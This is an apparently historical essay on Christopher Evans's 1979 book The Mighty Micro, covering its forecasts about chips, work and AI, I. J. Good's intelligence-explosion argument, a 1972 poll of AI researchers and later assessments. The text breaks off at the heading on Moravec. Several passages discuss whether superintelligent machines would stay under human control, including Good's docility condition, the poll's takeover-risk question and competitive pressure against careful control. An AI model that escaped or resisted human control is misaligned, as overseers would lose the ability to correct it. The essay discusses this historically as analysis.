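# Christopher Evans's 1979 forecast of ultra-intelligent machines in The Mighty Micro

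## Evans, the microprocessor and the idea of an ultra-intelligent machine before 1979

In *The Mighty Micro*, a popular science book published in 1979, the British psychologist and computer scientist Christopher Evans forecast how cheap computer chips would change everyday life by 2000. He also argued that computers would eventually become more intelligent than the people who built them. The standard term for such a computer, "ultra-intelligent machine", came from the mathematician I. J. Good, who defined it in 1965. Evans's everyday predictions were part of a public argument about chips and jobs in Britain in 1978 and 1979, but his prediction about intelligence came from a much smaller group, mostly artificial intelligence researchers, who had been discussing it for years.

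### Christopher Evans

Evans (1931–1979) worked in journalism and psychology before he turned to computers. *His Closest Friend* (Holliday, 2016), a profile built around his friendship with the novelist J. G. Ballard, is the fullest account of his career. After some years as a science writer, Evans took a psychology degree at University College London, finishing in 1960, and then a doctorate on vision at the University of Reading. The eye normally makes constant rapid movements, and Evans studied what people see when an image stays fixed on the retina. The picture breaks up into simpler pieces, which fade and come back in turn. Some scientists took such results as a sign that the brain assembles what we see from basic units.

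In 1964 he joined the National Physical Laboratory at Teddington, the government laboratory where Alan Turing had designed an early computer in the 1940s. He worked there until his death and came to head its sections for speech recognition and for "man-computer interaction", the study of how people use computers. His later papers covered automatic speech recognition, computer-based medical evaluation and an information system for people with disabilities.

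He and a Teddington colleague, Edward Newman, also proposed a theory of dreams in *Nature* in 1965. They suggested that sleep gives the brain time to clear its programs, much as operators clear a computer's, and that dreams occur when something interrupts the clearing. By 1979, Evans had therefore been treating the brain as a kind of computer for well over a decade. That view makes it easier to suppose that a better computer could outdo the brain.

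In a recollection that Holliday quotes, Newman later described Evans as a "gifted communicator" who was very good at finding the essence of badly presented material and at questioning the people who had produced it, but who was "not very creative". Newman meant this as praise. The description also fits the book, whose most dramatic idea was about twenty years old when Evans took it up.

In 1975 and 1976 Evans recorded a series of interviews with people who had built the first computers, and the Science Museum in London released twenty of the recordings on cassette. The interviews were part of the research for the book, according to SNAC's archive catalogue entry *Pioneers of computing, 1975-1976*. A retrospective in Communications of the ACM describes how Evans liked to finish by asking his guests how they had once expected computing to develop and where they thought it would go in the next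 ten or twenty years.

Some declined to answer. F. C. Williams, who had built one of the first computers at Manchester, replied that he had made one and "thought one out of one was a good score". Those who did answer talked mostly about cost. John Pinkerton, who had worked on the LEO, an early British business computer, pointed out that processing and storage kept getting cheaper while the cost of employing people tended to rise. The German pioneer Konrad Zuse expected that within a year or two a machine like his room-sized Z3 of 1941 would fit in a pocket. He also expected intelligence to get "cheaper and cheaper", which he did not think was good. Allen Coombs, who went furthest, thought that packing ever more circuits onto a chip would bring engineers "closer and closer to a brain which can learn", and that the next stage would be machines that found out for themselves what to learn, as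 a child does.

### The chip and the argument about jobs

A microprocessor is a single chip that contains a computer's central processing unit, the part that fetches instructions from memory and carries them out. In earlier computers, this unit took up circuit boards or whole cabinets. Manufacturers began selling microprocessors in the early 1970s, and by 1979 they were cheap enough to go into ordinary products. The same chip can run a cash register or a machine tool, depending on the program, so a manufacturer can spread the development cost of one design across millions of chips.

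In August 1978 the television presenter Magnus Magnusson told readers of *Personal Computer World* that a £500 kit now offered much the same performance as the first LEO, built in 1951, which he priced at £5 million. On those figures, the price of that performance had dropped ten-thousandfold in 27 years. Pinkerton's observation that wages were rising matters more than the exact ratio, because it meant that every year there were more jobs for which a machine was the cheaper option.

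On 31 March 1978, the BBC's science series *Horizon* broadcast "Now the Chips Are Down", a programme about the jobs that microelectronics might destroy. The prime minister, James Callaghan, said it was one of the shocks that had alerted the country to the issue, although he had already ordered a study of the subject that January. By the end of the year, his government had committed £40 million to promoting the technology. In 1979, an official awareness campaign attracted more than 50,000 people from business to workshops and gave presentations to over 12,000 trade unionists.

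The unions had good reason to listen. In Japan, employment in television manufacturing had fallen from 48,000 to 25,000 in the 1970s while output rose from 8.4 million sets a year to 10.5 million. Britain, already worried about its industrial decline, would lose jobs if its factories automated and face automated Japanese competitors if they did not. Clive Jenkins and Barrie Sherman of the white-collar union ASTMS accepted that both dangers were real in *The Collapse of Work* (1979). They foresaw a "jobs holocaust" but still wanted Britain to have its technological revolution early. Others saw a chance to be rid of the unions. Lord Spens told the House of Lords in May 1979 that silicon chips did not belong to unions, go on strike or need tea breaks.

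Jenkins and Sherman's union expected unemployment to reach 3.8 million in 1985 and 5.2 million in 1991. It was actually about 3.0 million in 1985 and 2.4 million in 1991, less than half the forecast for that year. The union had wrongly assumed that job losses would keep accumulating.

Almost all of this concerned machines that would do routine work more cheaply than people. Whether a machine might one day out-think its designers was a separate question, and the low price of chips was not enough to settle it.

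### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, had the central idea by 1959. He wrote in a report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

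The version usually quoted appeared six years later, in 1965, in the annual *Advances in Computers*. Good developed it from talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished the text in May 1964, according to his note in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, a blog post that reprints the key paragraph.

Good starts by defining an ultra-intelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine has to beat the best person at every intellectual activity by a wide margin, so one that only plays better chess or knows more chemistry than anyone does not qualify.

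Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so by definition the ultra-intelligent machine is better at it than any engineer. It could design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one again, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultra-intelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make.

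That conclusion holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good supposes that people will learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which will explain this only if it is already fairly well behaved. The condition is odd because the problem of control has to be at least partly solved before the machine can help with it.

The early steps of Good's argument are hard to fault because they follow mostly from his definition. A machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual task also surpasses everyone at designing computers. But Good overreaches when he says that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He may have been right that one would, but his paragraph does not show it. An explosion requires each new machine to find the next improvement quickly enough to keep the process going. If improvements get harder to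 find faster than the machines get better at finding them, progress slows down instead.

Good's argument says what would happen if someone built the first ultra-intelligent machine, but not when or whether anyone will. He judged separately that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). In the summary of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and said that designing it would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He also thought human survival depended on building it early. The date therefore depended on progress in brain science as well as in electronics, and only electronics had a record of steady improvement that anyone could extrapolate.

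By the end of the decade, Good's estimate of the date had become less precise. In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he wrote of "a few decades", which could run well past 2000, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers.

Evans may have got the argument from Good in person. The retrospective in Communications of the ACM quotes Good's answer to the closing question about the future. He expected the main advances to come from software and from "ultra-parallel" computers, which would do many things at once, as the brain does. But other people carried out further interviews for the series after Evans fell ill, and the article does not name Good's interviewer. Good is missing from the Science Museum's *Set of 20 interviews on audio cassettes 'Pioneers of Computing'* (1976), the list of tapes released under Evans's name. He and Evans may still have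 met, since the article quotes several other people who are not on the list. Evans may also have found the argument in science fiction, which he had read devotedly since his schooldays. In 1965 Good complained that hardly anyone outside science fiction made the point about machines designing machines.

### What AI researchers expected

Good was one man with a striking argument. The best evidence of what people in the field thought comes from a poll of 1972, which Donald Michie of Edinburgh University, one of the founders of British AI research, described in *Nature* the following year. The sample was sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. One question asked how many years it would be before computers showed "intelligence at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, read these answers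 off Michie's graph:

| Years from 1972 | Calendar year | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1977 | 0 |
| 10 | 1982 | 1 |
| 20 | 1992 | 17 |
| 50 | 2022 | 19 |
| More than 50 | After 2022 | 25 |

Müller and Bostrom label the last column as percentages, but the figures add up to only 62. Since 67 people were polled, the figures are more likely to be head counts, with five people not answering. If so, 18 of the 62 (29%) expected human-level machines within twenty years, and 25 (40%) thought it would take more than fifty. The median answer was fifty years, or 2022.

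The poll also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of the respondents thought the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Even so, AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that most respondents thought success would enrich human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to wither. The same page cautions that Michie's article says little about the method and that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll. No response rate is available, and the sample came from people who had chosen to work in or near the field, so the numbers are a rough guide at best.

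Some researchers took the takeover question seriously. In June 1972 Michie and nine others from the field and related industries met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como and discussed the threats that machine intelligence might pose to humanity.

These people had built much more modest systems. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, cited a program called DENDRAL that beat postdoctoral chemists at identifying certain classes of organic compound. A robot at Stanford University could assemble a car's water pump by touch from two pieces, a gasket and six screws. Outside such narrow tasks, programs soon ran into what researchers called the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities to check grows too fast for any computer to search. Sceptics were also attracting attention. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, and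 the mathematician James Lighthill's critical report on British AI research followed in 1973.

Michie remained optimistic despite this. He also answered the question about the future for the Pioneers series, and his answer was close to Good's argument, except that he expected the process to start sooner and with less capable machines. He predicted that programs holding expert knowledge would become research assistants in chemistry and astronomy, and then in machine intelligence itself, where they would help to build better programs. Michie called this a "tear away process", and expected scientists to realise between 1980 and 1985 that it had started.

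The poll asked about machines as intelligent as an adult, which is much less than Good's definition requires. Even so, only a minority expected them by 2000, though at more than a quarter of respondents this was not a fringe view. The belief that machines would overtake people at some unspecified time was more common. Evans shared that view with respected people if his forecast was undated, though a firm date before 2000 would have made him one of the optimists.

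### The book and its editions

Victor Gollancz published *The Mighty Micro* in London in 1979. Evans wrote and presented a six-part television version for ATV, but died of cancer at the age of 48 before it was broadcast. SNAC's *Evans, Christopher Riche* gives the date of his death as 10 October 1979. Viking published the American edition in 1980 as *The Micro Millennium*, and some later writers and catalogues use only that title.

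Coronet also published a British paperback, whose text differs slightly from the 1979 original. The Centre for Computing History's catalogue entry, *The Mighty Micro (1980 Edition)*, records it as a revision. According to Hillary's *In love with a computer*, a review in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* in November 1981, computing had moved so fast that the book needed updating within a year. Evans died before finishing the revision and Robin Webster completed it, so a prediction quoted from the paperback may include changes Webster made with an extra year of hindsight. Only the Gollancz hardback came out while Evans was alive.

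## What the book predicted and how it argued for machines beyond human intelligence

Evans had been talking about the coming changes for ten years before he published the book. Holliday reports that they were a main topic when Evans visited the science fiction writer Brian Aldiss one evening in January 1969, and that Aldiss built a book around the conversation. By 1978 Evans had four main predictions for the year 2000, which he expanded in *The Mighty Micro* and its television version. One of them concerned AI, but it described something far less capable than ultra-intelligent machines.

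### The predictions for 2000

The fullest account of what Evans forecast comes from someone who read him at the time. Dunham (2017), in *The Mighty Micro*, a blog post that borrows the book's title, recalls meeting these ideas halfway through a psychology degree and going into computing as a result. In Dunham's summary, Evans expected that by 2000:

- print would be virtually obsolete;
- teaching by computer would be starting to displace schools and teachers;
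- coins and banknotes would almost have disappeared;
- there would have been "substantial and dramatic advances" in AI.

Evans was sure which way things would change but less sure how fast. He allowed that the changes might take a decade or so longer, or arrive sooner, so it is fair to give his predictions until about 2010. He also expected more change than in the previous two centuries combined, a period that includes most of the Industrial Revolution. He thought the chip would outdo that revolution in little more than twenty years.

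The prediction about money is the easiest to check, because anyone can count how many payments people still make in cash. The prediction about AI is the hardest, because "substantial and dramatic" doesn't specify a task that a computer would have to perform. An enthusiast could count a strong chess program, and a sceptic could dismiss almost anything. The computer scientists polled in 1972 were at least asked about intelligence at the level of a human adult.

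Among Evans's many other forecasts, Dunham mentions self-driving cars that would not collide, robotic lawn mowers, doors that opened only to their owners' voices, a wristwatch that monitored the heart and blood pressure, and a flourishing computer games industry. Evans also predicted that by 2001 an entire library would fit into the space of a single book, according to the Centre for Computing History's museum catalogue entry, *The Mighty Micro (1st Edition)*.

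Some of these predictions were much safer than others. A book of 80,000 words contains about half a million characters, so a library of 10,000 such books contains about five billion. Engineers had been packing more data into less space for decades, and Evans's prediction of such a library only assumed that they would continue. A self-driving car, however, needs a program that can recognise a child at the kerb and guess what the child will do next, and in 1979 there was no trend of progress on that problem to extrapolate.

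Evans may have wanted his prediction of self-driving cars to come true. In an interview that Holliday quotes, he called driving "one of the biggest wastes of time", and he eventually gave it up for a chauffeured hire car in which he could dictate his work. A self-driving car would have let everyone else work while travelling too.

Some people in the computer business thought the public already expected too much of machines in the home. In *Who's Afraid Of The Micro Chip*, later reprinted in INMC 80 News, Johnston (1980), an editor at *Computer Weekly*, disputed a women's magazine's promise that a home computer could get the lawn mowed, the windows cleaned and the dinner cooked. Johnston argued that jobs like washing windows were far too complex for any general-purpose machine in the short or medium term. The objection does not rule out Evans's lawn mower, because a machine that only mows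 can get by on a few simple rules. But it does show how much harder the problem becomes when one machine has to do everything, as an ultra-intelligent machine would for intellectual tasks.

### Work, home and politics

Evans's social forecasts were bolder. He thought everyone would work a twenty-hour week and retire at fifty, though the museum's wording leaves it unclear whether he also meant this for 2001.

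Someone who works forty hours a week from sixteen to sixty-five does 49 years of full-time work, while someone who works twenty hours a week from sixteen to fifty does the equivalent of 17. If the same share of people had jobs, each hour of work would have to produce nearly three times as much to keep the country's output where it was. Output per hour would have to grow by about 5 per cent a year to reach that level between 1979 and 2001.

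Even if the technology saved labour, nothing guarantees that people would take the gain as free time. Jenkins and Sherman started from the same saving of labour and foresaw mass unemployment, which happens when some people lose all their work and the rest keep their hours. For everyone to gain free time, as Evans predicted, somebody would have to share the work out. Dunham adds that some people would take a second job to pay for a better house or private schooling, house prices would rise, and anyone content with twenty hours would fall behind. Only a limit on how much each person could work or own would prevent this, and it would be unpopular.

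Evans expected people to spend their new leisure on the arts, philosophy, science and other creative pursuits. He thought they would spend more of it at home, because they would work there too, and that cities would empty. In a January 1979 interview for *Penthouse*, he and Ballard speculated that the home would replace work as the centre of people's lives and that computers might meet many of their social needs. Holliday notes that Ballard had already written a horrifying version of that life in a 1977 short story. The fourth television programme, "The Introverted Society", included a prototype electronic book, which *Who Wants All These Cheap Computers Anyway* (D'Addario, 2013) likens to a Kindle.

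In politics, Evans predicted regular electronic referendums and the fall of communism. He thought communism would fall because people in poorer societies would become sharply aware of how much less they had than others. This argument relies on the spread of information and doesn't require intelligent machines.

Evans's forecast that the professions would lose influence depends at least in part on machines becoming more intelligent. Doctors and lawyers owe some of their standing to knowledge that their clients lack, which a cheap machine can store. They owe the rest to their judgement about individual cases. To take over that judgement, a machine would need something like the expertise that DENDRAL had in its narrow area of chemistry, but across a much wider field.

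### From cheap chips to ultra-intelligent machines

Evans made his general case for the chip by analogy with steam. Jack Shafer explains in *From Talking Toys to Talking Tools*, his review of the American edition for Reason, that the steam engine had amplified muscle power because it was cheap and portable, and that Evans expected the microprocessor to amplify brain power for the same reason. Evans expected the profit motive to spread the technology, because a company that refused to use microprocessors would lose its customers to one that did, as had just happened to makers of mechanical watches and calculators. He applied the same reasoning to countries in the television series. "Those who lag back will become steadily less competitive," he warned, and compared them to the countries that had missed the Industrial Revolution.

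With the predictions about AI in Dunham's summary, this makes a case in four steps:

1. Cheap microprocessors amplify brain power as steam engines amplified muscle power.
2. Companies and countries that do without them fall behind, so nobody can stop them from spreading.
3. By about 2000, there are dramatic advances in AI.
4. Eventually, there are ultra-intelligent machines with powers far greater than ours.

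Neither Shafer nor Dunham explains how Evans reasoned from the spread of chips to the advances in AI. Cheaper hardware is good evidence for the spread but much weaker evidence for the advances.

A fall in the cost of computing does not by itself make machines more intelligent, as a comparison then going round the industry illustrates. In June 1978 an executive told *Fortune* that if cars had improved as fast as computers over the previous thirty years, a Rolls-Royce would cost $2.50 and do two million miles to the gallon. The historian James Cortada, who came across the quotation, thought it might be the original of a joke that people have since told in many versions. The comparison is a fair picture of what had happened to the cost of computing, but the car would still need a driver to decide where to go.

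Shafer puts the limit well when he writes that the microprocessor can take over any task that "can be exactly defined and requires no human judgment". Someone first has to work out what the machine should do and write it down. A cheaper chip then lets them put the result in a million more products. But much of what we call intelligence is coping with situations nobody has defined in advance.

Speed alone does not help much here, because of the combinatorial explosion that had already defeated many AI programs. Suppose a program plans by checking every possible sequence of actions, with thirty choices at each step. Looking two steps further ahead means checking 900 times as many sequences, so a computer a thousand times faster gains only about two steps. Better software has to provide a way of ignoring most of the possibilities, as people do.

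Better hardware could also help software progress. Cheaper computers would let researchers try methods that had been too slow or too expensive to test, and a growing industry would pay more people to look for new ones. Evans's bet on large advances in AI within twenty years was therefore reasonable, but it depended on researchers having good ideas, and he had no trend from which to predict those.

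Another argument is needed to get from large advances to machines far more intelligent than us. Good's argument begins only once somebody has built the first ultra-intelligent machine. He hoped to build that machine using a "subassembly theory" of how the brain physically stores memories and meanings, which he had adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that groups of brain cells work together as units. Michie's "tear away process" would provide another route to such a machine, since it could start from quite ordinary expert programs.

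Good did appear in the last programme of Evans's series, "All Our Tomorrows", as one of four guests who discussed the future. The others were Barrie Sherman, co-author of *The Collapse of Work*, and the writers James Martin and Tom Stonier. Evans died before the series was complete, and its producer, Lawrence Moore, took over the finale with the guests, so it is unclear from the programme whether Evans and Good ever discussed the idea in person.

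Evans's main addition to Good's case is an explanation of how the work would be funded. Good thought humanity needed an ultra-intelligent machine to survive, but that need would not itself fund one. On Evans's account, nobody has to set out to build one, because each product only has to be slightly cleverer than the last and sell. Shafer describes how sales of games and gadgets were already raising large amounts of capital for the industry, and expected talking toys to lead to talking tools. Evans's account of the funding is more believable, but it holds only as long as the next step in intelligence is both possible and profitable.

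### When they would come, and who would be in charge

In Dunham's summary, the ultra-intelligent machines arrive "eventually". On the back cover of the American paperback, reproduced in Gizmodo's *The Micro Millennium (1979)*, the publisher promised a transformed world by 2000 but listed "ultra-informed machines programmed to solve world problems" among the things readers might see in their lifetimes. For a twenty-year-old reader in 1981, that could easily mean the 2040s. "Ultra-informed" is also a much weaker claim than "ultra-intelligent", since a machine could hold every fact in a library and be unable to use them intelligently.

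This made Evans more cautious about dates than Good, and put him in line with most of the researchers in the 1972 poll. Nobody could prove him wrong about the date or use his forecast to plan for it. His case for the chip did not depend on the forecast, and Shafer's review never mentions ultra-intelligent machines.

Evans was hopeful about how powerful technology would affect people. The television series suggested that it would make war unappealing and that theft would end once paper money disappeared, two ideas that D'Addario singles out as naive. The paperback's cover is similarly optimistic. Its phrase "programmed to solve world problems" implies that the machines will do as they are told, which Good had made a condition of his argument.

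Evans's picture of the future is also hard to reconcile with Good's definition. He expected science and philosophy to fill our free time, but these are intellectual activities, so an ultra-intelligent machine would be far better at them than any of us. People might still enjoy them as amateurs, but they would no longer make the discoveries.

Competition makes the problem of control worse, because meeting Good's condition might take time. If Evans was right that companies and countries cannot risk holding back, anyone who stopped to make sure the machine was docile could lose to a rival who had not.

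## Reception from 1979 and how the predictions stood in 2000

Few of the people who first responded to Evans discussed the problem of control, and several ignored ultra-intelligent machines altogether. They argued mostly about work, wealth and government. By 2000, many of the gadgets Evans predicted had appeared, but most of the social changes had not happened as he expected. It was still debatable whether his prediction about AI had come true.

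### The television series

ITV showed *The Mighty Micro* on six Mondays from 29 October to 3 December 1979, starting less than three weeks after Evans died. Video Detective's list of the programmes begins with "The Coming of the Microprocessor" and reaches AI in the fifth, "The Intelligent Machine", shown on 26 November. In *The Lost Hope of ‘The Mighty Micro’*, an essay prompted by the 2021 Conservative Party conference, the historian Olewicz describes the first five programmes as largely positive demonstrations of what computers could do. Evans's main worry was that Britain would fall behind unless somebody educated the public quickly.

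In the final programme, Good spoke of a "fear or hope" that robots would eventually do all the manual work and uninteresting clerical work. People might then work an average of one hour a week, compared with the twenty Evans had predicted. Good thought this would be pleasant if we knew how to use our leisure, but dangerous otherwise. He added that we don't know whether "humans are dispensable".

These robots leave the interesting work to people, so they are much less capable than the machine Good defined in 1965. Only the comment about humans being dispensable comes close to his old argument.

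The other guests kept to economics. Sherman expected two- or three-day weeks, but thought they would be hard to bring about because British people identify so strongly with their jobs. When asked what they are, he said, people answer that they are a joiner or a milkman. He foresaw mass unemployment and a society that would have to be run "at bayonet point" if Britain adopted the technology without changing its institutions. The alternative was to negotiate shorter hours and redistribute the gains.

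Stonier predicted that within thirty years, no more than 10 per cent of the labour force would work in "materials production". He was very close, since manufacturing, farming and mining together employed about a tenth of British workers by 2009. However, he expected robots and machines to cause the decline, and a good deal of the work had moved abroad.

Martin, who had once spent three hours a day commuting to Manhattan, wanted office workers to walk or cycle to a village office with a satellite antenna on its roof. He also thought people could sensibly speculate only about the next ten to fifteen years, which for Evans's 1979 book meant no later than 1994.

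Olewicz calls the series "arguably the most influential television programme ever shown in Britain" and credits it with the BBC's Computer Literacy Project, which put the BBC Micro into schools. That is probably too generous. The BBC's own history, *The Computer Literacy Project 1980*, begins its account of the project's origins with "Now the Chips Are Down", which aired nineteen months before Evans's first programme. The government's awareness campaign was also under way by then, so Evans's series may well have helped the effort but did not start it.

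Some people in computing thought this publicity was harmful. Johnston complained in the *Sunday Times* in June 1980 that the media, including "heavyweight television programmes", had left the public greatly overestimating what computers could do and believing that most people would inevitably lose their jobs. He didn't name Evans. His best examples came from newspapers, including one in Papua New Guinea that had told readers a 64K memory chip could hold 64,000 kilograms.

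### Reviewers and critics

Ballard picked the book for the *Guardian*'s Christmas reading feature on 13 December 1979, ten days after the series ended. In the line Holliday quotes, Ballard remembered Evans describing "the invisible technologies already hard at work remaking our lives". This was a tribute to a close friend who had just died, so it is weak evidence of what critics in general thought of the book.

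Jack Shafer, reviewing the American edition in Reason, was most interested in the economics. He saw a "strong possibility" that the microprocessor would shrink the state, because new businesses could win customers away from government mail, security and schools. He similarly described how engineers who lost their jobs when the space race ended had founded small companies and overtaken the industry's largest firms.

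Calhoun (1981), a sociologist at the University of North Carolina, disputed that kind of history in *The Microcomputer Revolution*. Calhoun cited Evans's book on the prospects of the computer industry but thought popular writing on the subject left out too much. The leading American producers of microprocessors were large, established corporations such as Texas Instruments and Motorola. In Japan, the government and five electronics companies had pooled $400 million for research between 1976 and 1980. Calhoun's argument is more convincing, and even Shafer acknowledged that taxpayers had paid for the first electronic computers through the arms race.

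Calhoun complained more broadly that popular books treated social change as something technology simply causes. He thought governments and trade unions would largely determine whether computers shortened the working week or raised unemployment. Evans also expected government by electronic vote. Calhoun worried that individual citizens would then be powerless against an instant majority unless they had associations to inform and protect them.

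The New Zealand reviewer Hillary reported that Evans ends the book by asking whether super-intelligent computers might find that great intelligence is not very pleasant and decide to limit their own development. If so, Good's intelligence explosion would stop, because a machine able to design a better one would choose not to.

The idea that the machines would choose to retire is not much to rely on. They would need to have feelings and be free to act on them, and every one of them would have to make the same choice, since a single exception could restart the process. Their owners would also want a say, and if Evans was right about competition, no company could let its best machine retire while a rival's kept improving. The idea may not be Evans's, since Hillary was reviewing the paperback that Webster had finished.

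Hillary also relayed a report that university doctors were seeing introverted students who had become emotionally attached to computers. Evans expected the "I'm in love with a computer" syndrome to become more common, and Hillary took his headline from it.

The harshest criticism of this kind of forecasting came from the political theorist Langdon Winner, whose *Mythinformation in the high-tech era* (1984) attacked the "almost religious conviction" that computers and easy access to information would automatically make the world better. One of his examples was a passage by Martin promising less commuting, fewer boring jobs and unlimited opportunities for creativity. Winner expected large corporations, public bureaucracies, intelligence agencies and the military to benefit most, because they were best placed to use the new systems. He expected most new jobs to be low-paid ones, such as janitor,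 hospital orderly and fast-food worker. He thought society could change this, but only by deliberate effort, which computer enthusiasts seldom proposed.

Television had also become more cautious about AI. The BBC's *The Thinking Machine* (1982), part of the series that launched the Computer Literacy Project, told viewers that scientists were "still a long way from equalling human thought, let alone surpassing it". During the programme, a microcomputer learned to win at noughts and crosses, partly by playing against itself. The game has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, so trial and error works well. The presenter Ian McNaught-Davis explained how hard it was for a computer with a camera to recognise that someone was sitting on a chair. A hospital in Leeds was already using a program to help with diagnosis, which the BBC considered valuable but primitive.

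None of this contradicted Evans, who had set no date for ultra-intelligent machines. The BBC added that the future "may yet present us with great surprises", but it gave viewers a much better idea of how far researchers still had to go.

### The predictions in 2000

The table scores Evans's main predictions, using British figures where the result differs by country. The dates come from Dunham and the Centre for Computing History, whose summaries do not always make clear which predictions Evans gave a year for.

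| Prediction | Date | Can anyone measure it? | In 2000 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print virtually obsolete | 2000 | Yes, from sales | Wrong: publishers issued over 100,000 new titles a year | Newspapers have shrunk, but printed books still sell well |
| Computers starting to displace teachers | 2000 | Partly | Wrong: schools had computers, but teachers ran the lessons | Still wrong for most pupils |
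| Cash almost gone | 2000 | Yes | Wrong: people made most payments in cash | Nearly right: roughly one payment in ten |
| Dramatic advances in AI | 2000 | Not without an agreed test | Debatable: strong programs for narrow tasks | Right on any reading |
| Twenty-hour week for all | Perhaps 2001 | Yes | Wrong: just under 40 hours for full-time staff | Wrong: about 37 hours |
| Retirement at fifty | Perhaps 2001 | Yes | Wrong: state pension age was 65 for men and 60 for women | Wrong: 66 and rising to 67 |
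| A library in the space of a book | 2001 | Yes, for a library of a given size | Right | Right many times over |
| Self-driving cars that never collide | "Soon" | Yes | Wrong: research prototypes only | Half right: driverless taxis work in some cities but still have collisions |
| Fall of communism | None given | Yes, country by country | Largely right: the Soviet bloc had collapsed | Communist parties still rule China and four other countries |

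The library is his clearest success. In 2000, an ordinary desktop hard drive was about the size of a paperback and held 20 gigabytes or more, enough for some 40,000 books as plain text. Communism also fell across eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, probably in part because people knew how much better others lived. The microprocessor was a much smaller part of the reason. East Germans had compared their lives with West Germans' for decades by watching western television on ordinary sets.

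Print survived partly because screens were unpleasant to read from for long. Calhoun had made this point in 1981 about the bulky cathode-ray tubes of the time, and said it "ought to give pause" to anyone predicting the end of print by 2000. He expected liquid crystal screens to be practical by then, and they were, but comfortable electronic books took longer, and Amazon didn't launch the Kindle until 2007.

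Evans had allowed an extra decade or so for his predictions, but very few of the failed ones came true in that time. Cash was still the most common way to pay in 2010, and debit card payments did not outnumber cash payments until 2017, according to the trade body UK Finance. Evans correctly predicted the move away from cash but expected it about a generation too early.

The most famous advance in AI came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Speech recognition, Evans's own field, had also improved. Calhoun reported in 1981 that a large IBM computer could recognise 1,000 words with only a little over 90 per cent accuracy, even from familiar speakers. By the late 1990s, dictation programs sold for home computers had vocabularies of tens of thousands of words, although they still made many mistakes.

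Outside such narrow tasks, machines were much less impressive. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), the roboticist Hans Moravec judged that the best robots cost as much as houses and had "insectlike intelligence". That year, a research car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98 per cent of a drive across the United States, but people had to work the pedals. In 2004, the American military research agency DARPA offered a prize for a driverless race across 142 miles of desert, but no vehicle got as far as eight miles.

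There was also little commercial demand for more general machine intelligence. The Los Angeles Times article *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species*, published in March 1999, reported that manufacturers wanted robotic arms and hands rather than HAL, the thinking computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Expert systems were useful, but usually only for limited jobs such as maintaining complex machinery. This weakens Evans's argument that the market would pay for ever more intelligent machines, because for twenty years customers mostly bought machines that did one job well.

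### Later verdicts

Later writers have mostly viewed Evans's predictions about gadgets favorably. Dunham thinks Evans would have been "fairly satisfied" with his record, and D'Addario was struck by how well the series anticipated online shopping and working from home. His predictions about smaller devices support their view. Husqvarna was selling a robotic lawn mower by 1995, runners could buy watches that showed their heart rate, and computer games had become a large industry.

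Evans missed the internet. Dunham reports that he expected electronic messages to arrive through "the family television set", and attributes this to the mindset of the 1970s. That explanation is too generous, because Calhoun, writing only two years after Evans, thought most computerised home appliances were trivial and that the real change would come from connecting computers to one another. He described electronic mail, newspapers that readers could choose from article by article, and offices whose staff worked at home. But Calhoun was wrong to expect automatic programming to put much of the programming profession out of business. By 2000, companies were struggling to hire enough programmers.

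Working from home shows how long people can take to use a technology they already have. Calhoun expected it to spread slowly, because managers would no longer supervise their staff directly and habits would be hard to change. Evans had expected cities to empty, but London's population was higher in 2000 than in 1979. Most office workers started working from home only because of a pandemic, and Olewicz was writing because ministers then wanted them back in the office.

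Dunham's other main criticism is that Evans overestimated the pace of AI. For 2000, this is fair if "dramatic" means a change that most people would have noticed in their own lives, and allowing the extra decade makes little difference. But Dunham's 2017 suggestion that machines more intelligent than us "may still be as far away as ever", which he kept when he reposted the piece in December 2023, looks worse now than Evans's forecast.

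The most serious criticism is that Evans was wrong about who would gain. Dunham argues that shorter hours would have upset too many powerful interests, and that the extra wealth would end up with a small elite. Olewicz blames politicians who prefer to preserve old working arrangements. The rows on hours and retirement support both critics on the result, since the full-time week barely changed and the pension age went up.

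British output per hour rose by roughly 60 per cent between 1979 and 2001, far short of the near-tripling that Evans's twenty-hour week and retirement at fifty would have required. That rise could have cut a forty-hour week to about twenty-five hours, but only if everyone had accepted 1979 incomes. Most people instead had more to spend, including on the computers Evans had told them about. But income inequality rose sharply in the 1980s and was still much higher in 2000 than when he wrote. Tax changes and weaker unions contributed to this as well as technology, much as Calhoun's argument would suggest.

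## Later forecasts of superhuman AI, from the 1980s to 2026

Evans gave no date for ultra-intelligent machines, so that forecast could not be proved wrong by 2000, as his forecasts about print and the working week were. Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil later named dates or date ranges, which made their forecasts easier to test. Like Evans, they relied on computing getting cheaper, but most also tried to work out how cheap it had to get.

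### Moravec's calculation

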